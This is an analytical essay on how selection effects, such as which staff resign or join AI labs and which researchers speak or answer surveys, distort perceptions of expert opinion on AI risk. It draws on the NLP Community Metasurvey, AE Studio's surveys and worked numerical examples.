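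*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, so the two men seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a worried person should do. Whether someone resigns or stays therefore can't be read as a measure of how worried they are.

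Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts about his departure. News outlets rarely cover an employee who stays because she thinks the safety work is going well, or one who leaves because AI no longer seems very important. This is an extreme case of selective visibility, and it makes a handful of resignations look like a movement whether or not one exists.

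Selection effects can affect careful reporting too. Nolan writes that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. These sources may well be right, and former employees can speak more freely than current ones. But people who were content with the culture were less likely to leave.

### How departures change the opinion left behind

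Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Of these, 200 are very worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, while the other 800 put it at 3%. In one year, 20% of the very worried leave, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | Very worried | Others | Share very worried | Mean estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 200 | 800 | 20% | 8.4% |
| People who leave | 40 | 40 | 50% | 16.5% |
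| Staff who remain | 160 | 760 | 17% | 7.7% |
| After 80 hires, a fifth of them very worried | 176 | 824 | 18% | 7.8% |
| After 80 hires, half of them very worried | 200 | 800 | 20% | 8.4% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, but the people who left are on average twice as worried as those who stayed. A journalist who interviewed both groups would therefore find a sharp disagreement between current and former staff. If the company polled its staff before and after the departures, it would find that concern had fallen slightly and might conclude that its safety work was reassuring people.

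The effect is small in one year but accumulates. If the same rates continued and a fifth of each year's hires were very worried, the share of very worried staff would fall to 11% after five years and eventually settle at about 6%. The last row of the table shows that hiring could prevent this decline if half of the replacements were very worried, which would exactly offset the departures.

The famous resignations are far too few to have such an effect on a whole company. If 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees were very worried and ten of them resigned, the very worried share would fall from 20% to 19.8%. Ten such resignations would matter a great deal in a small team. If 30 of the 40 members of a safety team were very worried and ten of them resigned, the share would fall from 75% to 67%. The team would also lose a quarter of its staff, perhaps including the people who had argued with management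 most often.

Growth probably changes opinion at these companies more than resignations do. In one early year, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. In a hypothetical case, 80% of those 300 people at Anthropic are very worried, but only 20% of the next 4,700 hires are. When the company reaches 5,000 employees, the very worried share is 24%, even if none of the original staff have left. If all 240 of the worried early employees have resigned, it is 20%. Hiring causes almost all of the decline in this example, and resignations, which attract the headlines, add about four percentage points.

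These percentages are invented, since nobody has published how worried Anthropic's early or later recruits were, but the direction of the difference is plausible. A company of 300 people can recruit mainly from a small community that shares its founders' fears, while a company of 5,000 also needs salespeople, lawyers and accountants. It can offer them shares in a very valuable business, which attracts people who have no particular view about extinction.

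### Why worried people stay or join

Anthropic gives people who worry about AI a reason to work there. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially, which pushes competitors to take more care. People who accept this may see joining Anthropic as the best way to reduce the danger, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the stronger their reason to join.

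In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, pausing to spend its lead over competitors on alignment research, and then pressing on. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed overall, but acknowledges that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably already improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Against the plan, CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, leaving very little time for the pause.

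An employee's decision to stay may therefore depend on the expected length of that lead as much as on the risk of extinction. This creates a less obvious filter, because worried employees who doubt they can do more good inside the company are more likely to leave. Suppose half of the 200 very worried employees in the example think they can do more good inside and half doubt it. If 4 of the first 100 leave and 36 of the second, the total is still 40, but the share who believe in working from the inside rises from 50% to 60% of the 160 who remain. After several more years at these rates, nearly all the worried people at the company would agree with its strategy, and outsiders might mistake their agreement for the considered judgment of the people who know the company best.

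The same selection affects the safety community outside the companies, which loses people who think they can help by joining one and gains people who have given up on helping from inside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe "Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers may be right, but they are probably not representative of safety researchers, because those who think better of Anthropic are more likely to work there.

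Coxon has joined the outside critics. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own. A survey of safety specialists that included the protesters but not the company's employees would show little support for Anthropic's approach, while a survey of the employees would probably show a good deal of support. Both results could be accurate, and the two groups could have held the same range of opinions a few years earlier.

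### Missing records of who leaves and why

Public evidence about departures comes almost entirely from people who chose to explain why they left. Measuring selection on exit would require comparing the departure rate among worried employees with the rate among everyone else. A list of resignations is not enough to calculate the first rate, because it omits people who left quietly and doesn't show how many worried employees there were in total.

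The companies could collect the rest of the data fairly easily. Anthropic has already got more than 1,300 employees to answer a poll in four days. It could add a question to such a poll about the chance of a catastrophe. An outside organisation could keep the names and, a year later, count how many people at each level of concern had left. It would have to publish only totals and keep individual answers from managers, or worried employees would have a good reason to lie.

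New recruits should answer the same question before their first day. So should people who turn down a job offer, since some of the most worried candidates may never join. Tracking where leavers go next would show how many move to another AI company, as Leike did, and how many leave the industry. With figures for joining, staying and leaving, researchers could calculate how much of the difference in views between two companies' staff comes from people moving between them and how much from people changing their minds after they arrive.

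## What researchers believe other researchers think

Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. Few fields survey their members often, so people pick up the prevailing views from talks, papers, social media and conversation, where some opinions are much easier to come across than others. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured these errors in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements about the field, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

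They took the idea from the organisers of the PhilPapers survey, who had also asked philosophers to predict one another's answers and who suspected that received wisdom in a field depends less on what people think than on "what most people think most people think".

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022. They sought the views of people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (5%) completed the questionnaire. Respondents guessed their colleagues' views by choosing one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the survey team averaged the midpoints. The figures below come from the version published in 2023.

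| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
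| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Respondents to the survey misjudged the field's opinion most on scaling, which means using more data and computing power. They thought the field was about evenly split on whether scaling would be enough, but only about one in six respondents believed it would be.

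Researchers gave these opinions more than four years ago, before the release of ChatGPT, and many have probably changed their minds since. The method is still useful because it can show where researchers are wrong about what others in their field think.

Part of the pattern may arise because people with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess about half, which makes every question look more evenly contested than it is. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility. On 23 of the 32 statements, the average guess was closer to 50% than the true figure was.

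Exactly half of the respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, so people guessing blindly would have been right on average, but the average guess was 38%. Similarly, 51% thought built-in assumptions designed by experts would be necessary, but the average guess was 37%. On all these questions, respondents overestimated support for scaling and underestimated support for the alternatives. Enthusiasm for large models was probably easier to come across than doubts about them.

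Alternatively, the guesses may have been more accurate than they look. Respondents were guessing the views of everyone who qualified for the survey, but their guesses were compared with the answers of only the 5% who took part. Of these, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, and only 22% worked in industry. If 47% of the whole field believed in scaling, believers must have been less than a quarter as likely as everyone else to respond. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. The shortage of people from industry can't explain the error about neighbouring sciences, because 68% of industry respondents wanted to draw more on them, still well above the average guess of 53%.

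Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who felt completely confident about their guesses were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident. But only about 16 people were completely confident.

The average guesses about AGI were almost exactly right. For the first two AGI statements, this is only weak evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views, because a guess of 50% would have missed by only seven or eight points. On the risk of catastrophe, a guess of 50% would have missed by 14 points and the average guess missed by one, so respondents as a group seem to have known that a large minority was worried. Michael and colleagues concluded that people addressing NLP researchers should not take either side of the argument about AGI for granted.

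### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, used a similar method in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds a second survey, of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on one of effective altruism's causes. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement, then how much they thought their community agreed. Nearly all of them came through posts on two online forums, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

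Most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, but thought their colleagues did. They generally saw alignment and capabilities work as compatible, but expected the community to see a conflict. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

They were much better at guessing which research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected that testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings would be popular, and that more theoretical work would be unpopular. This is probably because people show which research they favour by doing it, whereas someone who expects AGI in 15 years has little occasion to say so.

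The effective altruists expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks as its most promising causes, but participants gave higher ratings to global health and animal welfare. About 25% agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, though they had expected more than 40% to agree. AE Studio suggested that these expectations reflected the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy. If so, funding can make an opinion more visible, since everyone in a movement can see which projects get grants.

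This result may have arisen because participants were unusual members of the movement, rather than because they misunderstood it. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of effective altruists, objected that the most involved members favour work on AI and biological risks. Rethink Priorities' data included more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations. AE Studio accepted in reply that participants' guesses about the community fitted an earlier Rethink Priorities survey better than their own answers did. However, the two organisations had asked different questions, one about how promising each cause was and the other about how much money it should get.

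### Repetitions since 2025

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, most of them experts in relevant fields, how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040 (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). Participants also predicted the median answer in their own group of experts, and could earn more money for more accurate predictions.

| Group | People | Median answer | Average guess of the median |
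|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30% |

The groups' real medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, but their average guesses ranged only from 30% to 42%. People in every group seem to have had a similar idea of what an expert would say. The AI experts made the largest error, and it was the only one that could be confidently distinguished from chance, because there were too few forecasters to test.

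Caviola and Saad suggest that the AI experts may have thought they had insights their peers lacked, or that social pressure had kept their peers from voicing early dates. The survey may also have attracted people who expected digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed. At least one did allow for it, predicting that self-selection would push up the answers from researchers who specialise in digital minds.

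*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked the looser question of how far other researchers in the respondent's field shared their notion of intelligence. Respondents did not have to predict a percentage, so their answers are harder to score. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. The 16% who wanted to create intelligent systems were more likely to agree. This could be because people who already held that view chose to work on such systems, or because the work led them to it.

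Nobody seems to have repeated the full NLP exercise by early December 2026. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports polls by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. The organisers polled 14 researchers and users of an effective altruism forum, but didn't ask anyone to guess the results. In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which introduces a second round, they write that people they have talked to have "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands. One extra question per poll, asking people to predict the result, would have shown whose intuitions were right about the people who voted, though those voters may not represent the alignment community. One commenter pointed out that nearly half of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animals, digital sentience or extreme suffering, which is far from typical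 of the field.

### Why early dates and high estimates travel further

One reason for these errors is that people who expect AI soon have more to publish. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because they think it will exist by then, but the others have no reason to. A reader who collects predictions from the ten books will find only those five, with a median in the 2020s, while the median for all ten authors is around 2050.

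The same thing can happen when someone compiles a dataset. Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the MIRI dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

AI Impacts gives several other reasons to expect predictions to lean towards early dates. Something that may happen in ten years worries people more than something a century away, so those who expect AI soon talk about it more, and publishers are more interested in what they write. People also tend to state opinions that they think others don't share. For example, a web search finds more pages with the words "homeopathy works" than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. But this tendency should lead people to state unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones.

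AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys, which also ask people who expect AI late for a date. The median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys. This estimate is very rough, and surveys also have selection effects, but it suggests that the real bias is much smaller than in the example of the ten authors.

Journalists then repeat the most striking figures. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* took its headline from the NLP survey's 36%. The survey had 327 respondents from one branch of AI, and the 36% had agreed only that a catastrophe was plausible. The article also reported, though not in its headline, that 87% of the same respondents expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future.

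Lists of public risk estimates are even more selective because, like open letters, they include only people who volunteer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, quoted Geoffrey Hinton (a 10–20% chance of human extinction), Elon Musk (as high as 20%), Dario Amodei (a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly") and Evan Hubinger (more than 10% within a decade).

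All four figures are 10% or more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so four researchers picked at random would all have done so only about 2% of the time. The four men were answering somewhat different questions, and Axios didn't present them as a random sample. But a reader who saw only such lists would underestimate how many researchers put the chance below 5%.

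Some people who do worry also keep quiet. A commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* remembered feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of safety researchers, for fear of making the community "seem a bit weird". The commenter gave them anyway because they believed the survey was anonymous. Someone that uneasy in an anonymous survey might well say nothing in public.

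### Academic caution after the AI winters

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how academic AI researchers came to avoid talking about the distant future. Earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver, which gave the field a bad reputation during the periods known as "AI winters". Their successors became cautious and preferred rigorous results to predictions.

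Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, saw the effect at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California. He recalls that the participants were people from the technology industry, academics, and futurists, and that a young woman sincerely asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The futurists were eager to discuss such questions and the academics were not, so anyone collecting opinions there would have heard mostly from futurists.

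Outsiders could easily mistake the academics' silence for disbelief, because a researcher who thinks AGI is likely within 30 years and one who thinks it impossible will sound the same if both refuse to speculate. The surveys suggest that some academics were concerned, although few said so in public. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, a year before the Asilomar meeting, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

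Conitzer finds it harder now to sort people into groups. He says academics are still a little more cautious, but AI can already do so much that discussing its dangers takes less speculation. He also says it is very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't be able to do soon. This is one person's impression, and the people he meets at AI safety events are not a random sample of the profession.

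His account of one such event, in October 2026, shows how selection can work even within a single group. The organisers asked his working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and decided not to take part. The others, all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet might conclude that everyone in the group thought letting AI systems do this could be acceptable under the right conditions.

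### Whether each camp overestimates its own support

People who talk mostly to like-minded colleagues should tend to overestimate how common their own view is. Suppose that 58% of a field thinks AGI deserves attention, as in the NLP survey, and that people hear from each colleague who agrees with them twice as often as from each one who doesn't. If they judge only by what they hear, supporters will estimate the share of supporters at 73% and opponents will estimate it at 41%, so both groups will believe they are in the majority.

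The average guess in this example is 60%, only two points from the truth. The almost perfect average guesses about AGI in the real survey could therefore hide two groups with very different beliefs about what their colleagues think. Individual guesses did vary a lot on other questions. For example, 41% of respondents thought governments should regulate NLP systems and the average guess was 35%, but almost a third guessed less than 20%.

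Like-minded contact can't explain the error about scaling, however. In general, if a share *p* of the field holds a view and people hear from each like-minded colleague *r* times as often as from each of the others, the guesses are

supporters: *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

opponents: *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 17% and *r* at 2, supporters guess 29% and opponents 9%, for an average of 13%. If fewer than half of the field hold the view, no value of *r* raises the average guess above the true share, because most of the people guessing are opponents, who hear too little of it. The actual average guess was 47%, so supporters of scaling must have been easier for everyone to hear, or many respondents must have been guessing blindly. Visibility alone would explain the 47% only if everyone heard from each supporter about 4.3 times as often as from each opponent.

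There is some direct evidence that worried people overestimate how many others share their worry. The strongest believers in AI risk made this mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and Bensinger made it before his 2021 survey of safety researchers. There is less evidence about sceptics. The PhD student who told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers never considered AI improving itself may have been right about his or her own department.

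In AE Studio's results, by contrast, most alignment researchers thought their own view on AGI dates was less common than it was. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a well-known study by Prentice and Miller (1993) in which Princeton students felt less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student did. Students who misjudged the others this way were also less likely to act on their views and felt more alienated. An alignment researcher who wrongly thinks everyone else expects AGI within five years might likewise keep quiet about expecting it later, which would leave the others with the same false impression.

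Both effects can occur in the same group. For example, nearly everyone may overestimate how many colleagues expect AGI soon, with those who expect it soon themselves overestimating the most. Researchers could test for this by comparing the guesses of people who agree with a statement with the guesses of those who disagree. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so anyone could make this comparison for alignment researchers.

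These mistakes can change who works in a field. Michael and colleagues point out that an early-career researcher may avoid an important topic because other people don't seem to value it. A student who doubted scaling in 2022 and thought half of NLP researchers believed in it might have chosen another subject. If enough students had done so, belief in scaling would have become more common in the field without anyone changing their mind.
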